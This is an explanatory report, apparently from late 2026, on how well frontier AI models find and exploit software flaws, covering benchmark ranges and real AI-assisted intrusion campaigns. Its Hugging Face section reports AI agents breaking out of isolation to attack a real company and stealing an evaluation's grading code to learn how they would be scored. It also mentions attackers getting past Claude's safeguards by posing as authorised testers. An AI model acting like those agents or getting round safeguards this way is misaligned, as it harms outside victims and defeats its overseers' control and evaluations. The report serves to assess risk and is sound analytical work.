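Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing". Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl, including fixes for perhaps a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. He conceded that those tools had come first and had easier bugs to find. He also stressed that modern AI tools were far better at finding flaws than any traditional code analyser, so his scepticism was limited to this model's lead over its competitors.

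Many people attributed the result to curl being unusually clean. Epoch AI inferred in June that earlier tools had apparently found everything Mythos Preview could have found. The first explanation became much less convincing in late June, when curl released fixes for 18 flaws, one of them 25 years old. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* attributed the fixes to a community effort that followed the Mythos scan. Aisle found six of the flaws, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026).

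The next release fixed nine more. In the autumn Stenberg (2026) announced another 22, including curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023. That makes 49 security fixes in three releases. Most of those flaws were presumably in the code when Mythos Preview scanned it, and the model missed nearly all of them.

This is the best evidence against a large jump in the ability to find flaws, but it comes from one scan, and nobody has said how much that scan cost. Many people using different tools found the later flaws over five months. A fair test would have let Mythos Preview search for as long as they did.

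In November, a newer Anthropic service sent the curl project 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Anthropic doesn't officially say which model the service uses. *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others weren't bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described. The share of correct reports was 91% if ordinary bugs count, but only 11% if they don't. The curl team had recently become stricter about what it counted as a vulnerability, so comparing false-positive rates between projects requires knowing which standard each one used.

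### Firefox, Cloudflare and the British government

By contrast, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mythos Preview had found 271 of the bugs fixed in a single version of the browser, and Mozilla rated 180 of those as high severity. An attacker would usually have to combine even a high-severity bug with other flaws to take over a computer, because Firefox has several layers of protection.

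Mozilla credits both better models and its own improved methods for using them. Its engineers built a harness that writes and runs a test for each suspected bug, which removes most of the speculation about whether the bug is real. They developed it with Opus 4.6, which had already found many unknown flaws, and switched to Mythos Preview when they got access. The monthly figures give a rough idea of how much each change contributed, with fixes rising to between 60 and 70 in February and March, before the April surge. Rob Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, concluded from these numbers that both the harness and the new model made a large difference.

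The April figures allow a closer comparison, because Mozilla ran several models through the same system. Mythos Preview accounted for about 308 of the month's fixes and other models for about 37. Mozilla doesn't say how much computing power it gave each model, so the eight-to-one ratio could exaggerate Mythos Preview's advantage. But Opus 4.6 had searched first and had presumably found some of the easier bugs. Outsiders, who didn't have Mythos Preview, reported 41 of the bugs fixed that month, and Mozilla had noticed a significant increase in such reports. Public models and greater interest were evidently helping to uncover bugs too.

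Firefox is a far larger program than curl, and Mozilla spent months fitting its system to the code. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. The curl team received one report from a person who is not known to have had such a system. The two results may therefore reflect the size of the target and the effort behind the search more than the model's ability.

*Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) describes how Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for millions of websites, ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. The company also tested other leading models in its harness. They found quite a few of the same flaws, but they tended to stop after a thoughtful description, without proving that anyone could exploit the flaw. Mythos Preview could write a test program, run it, learn from the failure and try again. It could also combine several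 minor bugs into one serious attack.

This helps explain why people who used the model to look for flaws might find it much better even if it didn't discover many more. A report with a working demonstration takes less time to check. Cloudflare found the model's reports clearer and less hedged than its predecessors', and Anthropic says the company found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, with fewer false positives than it would expect from human testers. Cloudflare was a Glasswing participant and sells security products, so it isn't neutral. But it admitted that other models had found many of the same bugs, which didn't flatter its partner's product.

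Cloudflare also got poor results when it asked a model to search a whole code collection. It got better results from around fifty copies working at once, each looking for one kind of flaw in one place, while a separate copy tried to disprove their findings. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reached a similar conclusion. It describes a month of weekly sessions in which teams from nine public bodies used frontier models to search the government's published code. They made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding, not counting staff time. Some findings were critical, including a flaw that would have let a stranger run commands by posting a specially written comment, while others were already known.

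The government's summary was that "the model matters less than how it's used". It cites AISI's research for the claim that many models at or near the frontier scan code about equally well when people organise the task properly. The exercise itself is weak evidence for this, because the teams built different systems and the case study doesn't compare models. The claim also covers only models at or near the frontier, so it is compatible with the Windows study, in which the open-weight models did far worse than the leaders.

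Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranked Mythos 15th out of 17 at finding a class of flaw that lets a user open another user's records by changing an identifier. An open-weight model beat it for $4.29 a run. Semgrep, which sells a competing harness, admits that it scored Mythos by a different method from the others, and that the product it tested was looking for many kinds of flaw at once. Still, the result fits Fort's description of a jagged ability, and a company that mainly worries about this kind of flaw might be better off with a cheaper tool.

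### How later models compare

Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, it succeeded in 36.7% of attempts on CyScenarioBench, the security firm Irregular's test of complete attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8.

OpenAI had caught up by July, a little over three months after the April announcement and in about half the shortest time Anthropic had predicted. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol joined the Mythos models far above the earlier trend when Epoch updated its index that month.

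A short lead makes Mythos Preview less special, but it also means that the ability was spreading faster than expected. Wiblin had said in April that the model could break into almost any computer on Earth, a claim he later withdrew as overstated. But he argued that the right response depends on what AI models can do and how quickly they are improving, and that one model's lead over its rivals is mostly irrelevant. He thought people should have worried more if GPT-5.5 had really been as good as Mythos Preview. Aisle's results are also a reason to worry more, because they suggest that one company could not keep the ability to itself.

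Open-weight models had not caught up by the summer. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June, scored less than half of what Mythos Preview did on ExploitBench, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*. It performed about as well as Claude models from the previous November and February, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warned that this lag of four to seven months did not predict when open models would match the jump that came in April. A model that keeps a constant lag during steady progress can still take longer to match a sudden improvement. The Windows study suggests that the gap in discovery was still wide that November, though it compared open models with newer rivals and did not include Mythos Preview.

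## Whether the models can break into well-defended systems

An exploit gives an intruder control of one machine. A well-defended company expects this to happen occasionally and arranges its network to keep the intrusion from spreading. Mythos Preview's skill with exploits therefore didn't show whether it could take over such a company's network, and as of April no outsider had tested this. People who thought the alarm was overblown relied on this lack of evidence for most of the year, until AISI provided some in December.

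### The Last Ones

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack instead of solving one puzzle. The Last Ones, its best-known range, imitates a small company's network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from finding the machines on the network to controlling all of them. The model starts with a connection to the network and gets no human help, but AISI designed the network with a vulnerable path for it to find.

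In April, the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every step, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

That average overstates how close Mythos Preview was to routine success, because the later steps take longer. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours for the whole attack, and that an earlier model's best run, which also reached 22 steps, had covered about six hours of that work, less than half. By April, AISI's estimate for the whole attack was 20 hours.

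However, AISI stopped every run at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. Earlier models had made up to 59% more progress with 100 million tokens than with 10 million, and the person running them needed no technical skill to get the improvement. An attacker willing to pay for more tokens might have succeeded more often than three times in ten.

AISI nevertheless wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The range, The Last Ones, had no defenders or defensive software, and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. It could therefore keep trying different attacks, while an intruder in a real company might be caught after a few attempts.

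A model's success rate on a defended network depends heavily on the chance of being caught at each step. Suppose a company's security staff had a 5% chance of catching the intruder at each of the 32 steps. The intruder would get through all of them unnoticed only 19% of the time, so a model that succeeded in 30% of attempts on the undefended network would succeed in about 6% on the defended one. If the chance were 1% per step, the model would succeed in about 22%. Nobody had measured the real chance, so the April result was compatible with a model that defenders would nearly always stop and with one they would barely slow down.

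AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker had already entered.

The second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to finish it in April. The model got stuck in the ordinary computer network that leads to the industrial equipment, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack the equipment itself.

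In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview on the same two ranges, with no defences added since April. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that the newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. These samples are too small to measure the improvement well. A model with a constant 45% chance of success would succeed three times or fewer in about a quarter of sets of ten attempts, and six times or more in another quarter. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before, so this is clearer evidence of progress.

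### Lower scores in June

A month later, a team at Fudan University in China published a test on which the best models did much worse. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on two kinds of task. In the first, the system got the address of a web application and had to find and exploit its flaws. The 15 real applications had 110 flaws in total, some previously unknown and some added by the researchers. In the second, the system got an entry point to a simulated company network and had to spread from there. The eight networks contained 156 machines in total.

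GPT-5.5, running in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, did best. It solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks.

These figures are not directly comparable to the 3 in 10 that GPT-5.5 achieved on The Last Ones, because AISI counted an attempt as a success only if the model took over the whole network, while Liu and colleagues counted individual tasks. They also made the flaws harder to find. The vulnerable pages of a web application might have no visible link, many machines in the networks had no flaw at all, and a system could reach some machines only through others. Some networks had protective software, monitoring, and honeypots (decoy machines meant to reveal intruders). Each system could take only a limited number of steps.

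Liu and colleagues also ran the tasks with hints, which helps show where the difficulty was. For the web tasks, the hints could include which pages were vulnerable and the kind of flaw in each. For the networks, they could include a map and the published flaws on the machines. With more concrete hints, GPT-5.5's scores rose to 33.0% on the web tasks and 46.3% on the networks. So when it had to find the web flaws itself, it missed about half of those it could exploit with hints. But it still failed two thirds of the web tasks with the hints, so searching was only part of the problem.

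A score of 16.1% also understates the risk. It amounts to about 18 of the 110 flaws, and an intruder may need only one. The applications averaged about seven flaws each, so if the model had a 16% chance of exploiting any given flaw, independently of the others, it would exploit at least one in about 70% of the applications. The true share is probably lower, since a model that finds one flaw in an application is likely to find others there, and some flaws are of little use to an intruder.

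The tests on defended networks gave early evidence about stealth. Some AI systems changed their attack code until it got past the protective software. Others entered honeypots or left warning signs that a security team could have acted on. Liu and colleagues concluded that the systems could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish. But the systems did find flaws that nobody had planted, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular image-generation tool.

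### Irregular's hardened targets

Unlike AISI and the Fudan team, the security firm Irregular does not plant flaws in the targets for its test, FrontierCyber, so nobody knows beforehand whether a particular target can be beaten. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) explains that the targets are real phones, databases, online services and networks with their normal defences switched on, and that Irregular gives no hints. The firm estimates the difficulty from factors such as the strength of the defences and how many people have already searched the product for flaws, then checks the estimate against the models' results.

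Many attempts end partway, so Irregular hides markers that reveal partial success. For instance, a phone's web browser should not be able to tell which other apps are installed. Irregular installs an app with a unique name, and if that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has almost certainly got past the browser's limits.

Irregular used this test on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's Critical-rated model from September. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, and that attackers using it could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. The model did not succeed against any fully hardened target.

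The firm also gave the model shorter exercises in single skills. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July. It averaged 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. It scored 52% on evasion, or getting past detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If those exercises are representative, OpenAI's models became better at attacking over the summer without becoming better at avoiding detection. That is encouraging for defenders with good monitoring teams, and it makes the absence of such teams from most tests more important.

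### Zero Energy

After April, AISI built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) gives the results for the hardest of them.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the American security firm SpecterOps. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the network's defences, drawing on the technical report. The company keeps user accounts in three separate systems, for the office, network management and research, so an intruder who takes over one does not automatically control the others. Administrators do their most sensitive work on a dedicated computer. The network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and its machines run protective software.

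AISI did not deliberately build a way into the test system. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

Each model started with ordinary hacking tools on a computer connected to the network, but had no passwords. It had to obtain the scrambled copy that Windows stores of the main administrator's password for the research system, which would give it control of that system's machines. AISI gave it no other information.

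GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, reached the goal in all 12 of its runs. Its median time was 15.4 hours, and its median cost was $168, for about 73 million tokens. GPT-6 Astra reached the goal in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. Its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run lasted 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and this was the run behind the five-hour figure in many headlines.

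Twelve successes in a row are more informative than three in ten. A model with a 78% chance of success on each attempt would succeed twelve times in a row only about one time in 20, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on this network is probably higher than 78%. On Irregular's short network exercises, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94% and GPT-6 Astra 100%, which looks like a small improvement. But on Zero Energy, the older model never succeeded, while the newer one succeeded every time. The short exercises were too easy to show most of the difference, as also happened when people first compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5.

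AISI found the way the models worked as striking as their scores. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges and took it as a sign that the models were better at solving problems alone. The range itself may explain part of the change, since a model has no reason to study a system's defences when it can get in easily. But GPT-5.6 Sol made no progress against the same defences, so the models must have changed as well.

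The result also surprised AISI, which knew the network well. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the test. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale since September.

### What the network lacked

The most serious flaw in the test was an accidental error in a router's settings, which let the models reach protected internal servers from their starting computer. They should first have had to take over one of the machines that face the outside world. AISI's checks had missed the error. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI describing this as a position of "assumed compromise", meaning that the test began as if an intruder had already got in.

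The test therefore did not show that the models could break into this network from the outside. The results still matter because many intruders skip that stage too. Someone who has tricked an employee out of a password starts inside with a working account, which the models did not have. The test also can't show what would have happened without the error, though the error arguably made it more realistic. Specialists spent five months securing a small network and still left a mistake in it, and most companies have larger networks and less time. AISI plans to correct the error and run separate tests starting outside and inside the network.

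Two of the network's technical defences were also weaker than they should have been. AISI had to switch off a group of Windows protections that did not work well on its simulated machines. One of them, Credential Guard, isolates login secrets so that an intruder who controls a computer can't simply collect them. The machines also had no patches issued since the start of September, so they lacked Microsoft's record October update when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. Zero Energy therefore did not meet the definition of a well-defended system used here, which requires current patches. Only another run with the protections on and the patches installed could show whether the models' routes depended on these gaps.

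The network's protective software worked automatically, but there was also no person or AI system to investigate its alerts, shut off infected machines or change stolen passwords. The length of the attacks suggests that monitoring could make a difference. An attack of median length that began at 6 p.m. on a Friday would end at about 9:30 a.m. on Saturday. Staff on duty overnight would have about 15 hours to notice it, but a security team that works office hours would find out on Monday. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, started at the same time, would have ended before midnight.

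According to Diario TI, Peter Haigh of the NCSC said that attacks like these could be detected, but that detection would help only if defenders reacted in time. AISI did not measure how often the models it tested triggered alerts that defenders could have acted on. Irregular's evasion scores suggest that the models would have triggered many, though Irregular did not include GPT-6.2 Astra in that assessment.

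Booz Allen Hamilton, an American defence contractor, has tested a more active kind of defence. It ran 18 American and Chinese models and found that a leading one could take over a network from first entry to full control without human direction. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen* reports that when the company used countermeasures against AI attackers, their success fell by more than 95%. The company announced these results together with a new product that plants false leads to draw AI attackers away from valuable machines. It has an obvious interest in reporting a large effect from its own product, and attackers who know about such decoys can tell their models to expect them. Even so, a test with active defences is more relevant to whether models can break into well-defended systems than another test without them.

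Zero Energy was also small and kept everything on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations now rely on outside cloud services to check who is logging in and to run some of their security. The simulated network had no real employees, whose mistakes an intruder could exploit, and none of the forgotten old machines found on most corporate networks, which probably made it harder to attack than a real one. AISI also kept the models off the internet, where they could have looked up techniques and downloaded tools, and this probably made the attack harder too.

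AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. Those safeguards limit who can use the models' hacking ability without reducing the ability itself. When OpenAI tested attempts to talk its models into forbidden hacking help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A patient attacker could keep rephrasing a request until one version got through. Completing 15 hours of attack that way would be much harder, because the attacker would need the model's help repeatedly while OpenAI monitored the account.

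### Why AISI called the result a floor

AISI wrote that its findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post. The NCSC, which had helped with the range, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today.

AISI tested the models without human guidance, on limited budgets and with software that others could improve. An attacker with human guidance, a larger budget or better software would get more out of the same model. AISI also thought that behaviour it had never seen before was a reason to suspect the models had abilities its test had not brought out.

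The NCSC was describing organisations. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Haigh also said the test provided no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team, the staff who watch a network and respond to alarms. Suppose a burglar gets into the safe of a well-locked hotel on 12 nights out of 12 while the guard is on holiday. She can do at least that much, and might do it faster with a partner, but this is little evidence of whether she could get past a guard.

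The score is a floor for what the models can do from inside a network whose defences match Zero Energy's, but not for their ability to break in from outside, because the router error gave them that access. A corrected test could produce a lower score.

Haigh warned in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models changes the calculation for every organisation. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. He based this on the security practices that the NCSC commonly encounters, and noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. His reasoning is sound for companies that have weaker settings than Zero Energy and nobody monitoring their networks. If a company has weak settings but an alert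 security team, whether the reasoning holds depends on the team, and no AISI test has yet included one. Help Net Security reports that Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

He also expected models that anyone can download to reach a comparable level during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that they lag the frontier by four to six months. Counting from GPT-6 Astra's release in September, they would catch up between January and March. But open models can take longer to match a sudden jump, so the broader forecast of "during 2027" is safer.

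AISI said that the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical. A model can earn that rating by exploiting unknown flaws across many well-protected systems, but Zero Energy is weak evidence of this ability because it is one simulated network. A model can also qualify by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. The test comes much closer to showing this, since the models were given only a goal and invented much of their approach. But again, it doesn't show that they could have started the attack without the router error.

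Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra could not beat fully hardened targets seems to conflict with AISI's. The most likely explanation is that the two organisations use "hardened" differently. Some of Irregular's targets are individual products, such as a phone, that many skilled people have already searched for flaws. Zero Energy is a network of standard products that specialists had configured carefully. A network offers more places to look, and its security depends on hundreds of settings working together. A model may find a combination of settings that fails, yet be unable to break a single product that its maker has spent years strengthening.

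### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Unlike any simulation, the July intrusion into Hugging Face involved a real company that didn't know it was part of a test, because OpenAI had not meant its agents to leave their test environment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been looking for information about how OpenAI would score them.

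The agents also reached systems outside Hugging Face. In an account that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #195* (2026), OpenAI said that five agents had run commands on its own research computers, changed the evaluation's settings and taken the private code that graded it.

This attack is stronger evidence than any cyber range test that AI agents can break into a working company without a person directing them. OpenAI said Astra was not involved, so the attack did not use the models that later solved Zero Energy. By August, the claim that such attacks worked only in simulations was wrong.

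The intrusion's implications for well-defended networks in general are much less clear. Hugging Face has skilled engineers, but it hosts models and programs that strangers upload, which gives outsiders more ways to reach its systems than they would have at a bank, for example. One successful intrusion also doesn't establish a success rate. If the agents had tried 50 companies and broken into one, people would have heard mostly about that one. The intrusion also involved 700 cooperating agents, while AISI tests a single model on a range. One agent may be unable to do what 700 can, although a well-funded attacker could buy the computing power to run that many.

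Other incidents from the same months are weaker evidence than their number suggests. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 cases, disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October, in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or testing. About half affected an outside party. Some of these involved misuse of public web forms, such as those of the US State Department, which doesn't test a network's defences because anyone can open the forms.

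OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm one that its Gemini model had carried out in May. These companies had records of what their own agents were doing and still took months to recognise or report it. An ordinary company has only its own logs, and it has to spot an intruder in hours. A response team's value depends on that speed, but neither the simulations nor the live cases show how often real teams achieve it against AI.

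### Which defences each test included

None of the main tests up to December combined all four parts of a well-defended system: hardened settings, current patches, monitoring, and people who respond to alarms.

| Test | Settings and patches | Automated protection | People or AI who respond | Way in left by the testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (April and May) | Weak by design | None | None | Yes |
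| Cooling Tower (April and May) | Weak by design | None | None | Yes |
| AgentCyberRange (June) | Flawed machines and applications among sound ones | In some networks | Monitoring in some networks | Yes, alongside real unknown flaws |
| FrontierCyber (GPT-6 Astra) | The real product's own, at a fixed version | The real product's own | None described | No |
| Zero Energy (December) | Hardened, but with patches from before September and some Windows protections off | Yes | None | None intended, but a router error gave access to internal servers |

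## What attackers have done with AI

Tests like Zero Energy show what a model could do for an attacker. Real attacks are harder to study, because most of what the public knows about them comes from companies that sell AI or protection against it. Some of the best evidence comes from attackers who carelessly left their AI systems open to view.

### The first cases

In mid-September 2025, almost seven months before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. The users were attacking about 30 organisations, including technology and financial companies. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November and attributed it to a group working for the Chinese state. According to Dagens PS's *Cyberattacker ökar kraftigt när hackare tar hjälp av AI*, Claude automated 80 to 90% of the campaign, from mapping the targets to extracting data. The attackers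 posed as security consultants doing an authorised test and split the harmful work into steps that looked innocent.

The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* calls this campaign the first documented cyberattack orchestrated by an AI. People reportedly made only strategic decisions, such as which targets to attack and whether to take the data. Some outside researchers doubted that the campaign was as successful or as autonomous as Anthropic reported, and complained that they could check too little of its account. The figure of 80 to 90% is the share of the work that the attackers automated. They could have automated nearly all of it and still broken into very few of their targets.

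In May 2026 Google reported that a crime group had used AI to find a zero-day. This was closer to what Anthropic had warned about in April than most of the other attacks described here, which relied on old flaws and stolen passwords. It is a single case, so it doesn't show how often criminals find zero-days with AI.

Over the summer, the security company CrowdStrike, one of the Glasswing partners, found four previously unreported attackers who had left their AI hacking systems in folders that anyone on the internet could open. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは。クラウドストライクが解明* (2026) reports that one attacker had entered at least 15 medical institutions in Argentina and taken passwords and patient records. The least skilled of the four, who had only a basic knowledge of security, gave Claude Code 819 sets of instructions copied from a public collection, and it broke into government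 and private systems.

That case weakens Anthony Grieco's argument in May that using a model well takes skill, because the attacker relied on other people's instructions for that skill. CrowdStrike thought, with moderate confidence, that AI agents might be turning basic intrusions into a commodity.

An attack that began on 31 August shows how quickly AI agents can break into many organisations. According to a timeline from GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, the agents targeted organisations running PaperCut, a program for managing office printers. They entered 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. Those times cover only the last stage of the attack, because the attackers had spent the previous evening preparing a kit for each target and trying the attack on an Australian organisation.

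### ARTEX

ARTEX, an agentic attack framework, received more attention than any other tool in the autumn. Such frameworks connect AI models to hacking tools so that the models can plan and carry out steps themselves. A programmer known as Autumn-27 released ARTEX free in July 2026 and said it was only for authorised penetration testing. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the operator connects it to one from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek or another developer and names a target. A planner then divides the intrusion into tasks for several agents, which share a record of what they find.

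On 13 November the FBI warned that various attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, attackers in some intrusions had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI thought the tool was particularly effective against systems that companies neglect, such as supplier portals and old services. It also warned that people with little expertise could use ARTEX for sophisticated attacks.

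Autumn-27 withdrew the code on 8 October because of the abuse, but others had already copied it. Localised versions and a paid edition, ARTEX PRO, still circulate. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, though IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* points out that nobody knows how many belonged to criminals.

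This weakens the reassuring evidence from cybercrime forums. Hughes, Collier and Thomas found no sign of the trade in copies and guides that they expected a really useful tool to create, but their last threads date from 10 July, the month ARTEX appeared. ARTEX now has copies and a commercial edition, so it meets at least part of their test for a useful tool. In October the security company Bitsight reported that discussion of autonomous agents was surging on criminal forums.

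Reports of ARTEX attacks often confuse the number of targets with the number of victims. In October, attackers compromised ConnectWise Cloud Backup, which stores copies of other companies' data. Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with China. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer environments, but IBTimes UK explains that the figure counts attempts to sign in. The security company Huntress found at least 162 compromised customer environments, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. That is about 7% of the larger number, but still many victims for one campaign.

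The figures for Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, vary even more. CrowdStrike reported that the group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations, including several foreign ministries, in 11 days from 17 October. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) puts the number compromised at about 140, which combines confirmed break-ins with those that CrowdStrike inferred with moderate confidence. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers did something further inside the network, such as installing a hidden way back in, at only nine organisations. Nine is a minimum, because CrowdStrike can't see into every victim's network, so the 200 reported attacks could include anything from nine serious intrusions to well over a hundred.

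Some of the clearest evidence of harm comes from South Korea. A Chinese-speaking attacker used ARTEX and Claude Code against three large banks and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. In a separate case, police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations that took about 8.2 million records, mostly with the help of ARTEX. Police have less reason than a security company to exaggerate the role of AI, and they can examine the suspects' computers, but no court has yet tested the police account.

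### More than 100 break-ins for $5,000

Besides ARTEX, attackers have used Cairn, an open-source program that shares out problems among AI agents. In early October Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, began scanning the internet for exposed copies of Cairn. He found about two dozen that people were using maliciously, and could watch them work. The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*, a Reuters story, describes the busiest of these attackers, a Chinese speaker who gave the agents fewer than 100 characters of instructions.

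From 25 September, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites, mostly online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. They got into more than 100. A successful intrusion typically took about 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that the whole campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or $50 for each break-in. The estimate leaves out the attacker's time and any equipment.

The attacker spent only about $4 on each website and could afford to fail at more than nine in ten of them. A person who had to spend 23 hours on each target would choose targets carefully. Agents at this price make it worthwhile to attack small shops that were never worth a skilled person's time.

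Fagerland's evidence is unusually direct because he saw the attacker's own system, and Reuters independently examined the activity and identified victims. But the count of more than 100 relies heavily on the agents' own records. Amazon's decoy systems captured what it believed to be ARTEX agents in October and November, but it similarly could not verify the agents' reports of what they had done elsewhere. *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026) notes that The Next Web could not confirm all of the Cairn intrusions either.

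The companies that replied to Reuters described fairly minor incidents. SharkNinja, the household appliance maker, confirmed that the attacker had hit a separate site for product support. Deere, the tractor maker, said it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and saw no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information. Cummins said it was investigating a supplier's website, and two smaller businesses acknowledged break-ins. Reuters could not determine how much data the attacker had stolen. Fagerland thought the attacker wanted lasting access to the shops' payment systems for later use, so the harm may not have happened yet.

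### What people still did

Fagerland concluded that commercially available agents could now carry out complex intrusions without supervision. Rohit Nambiar, who worked on Google's report about ARTEX, seemed to disagree. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, he saw no evidence of fully autonomous hacking yet and called the campaign a "warning shot" by unsophisticated attackers.

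Part of this disagreement is about what "autonomous" means. A person chose the kind of target and the general tactics in the Cairn campaign, and the agents did nearly everything else. That counts as autonomous if the word requires only that no person guide the individual steps, but not if it also requires that no person set the goal. The stricter definition would exclude any AI pursuing a goal set by a person, however capable the AI was.

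In other campaigns, people did more. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes how Vapor Panda's operator stepped in at decision points with written instructions. To attack a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a stolen file from 2022 containing secret keys. The organisation had probably never changed the keys, so the agent could use them to read officials' mail. The agent did the rest quickly, but without the stolen file it would have needed another way in.

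The security company Kaspersky investigated a campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The attackers made the first break-in by hand, explored for a day, and then did nothing for two weeks. Once they had installed an AI agent, it mapped the network in about five hours. A few days later, it spread to other machines and copied a database in under an hour. Within three to four days of installing the agent, the attackers had administrator accounts for the whole network.

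Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that a Chinese-speaking attacker had a DeepSeek model search for targets, obtain exploits and start attacks on its own. But the attacks with a confirmed effect were the ones the attacker carried out manually. Gambit Security drew a similar conclusion about Russian-speaking extortionists who used Cursor, an AI programming tool, against seven companies. According to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*, experienced criminals were using agents to remove slow manual steps.

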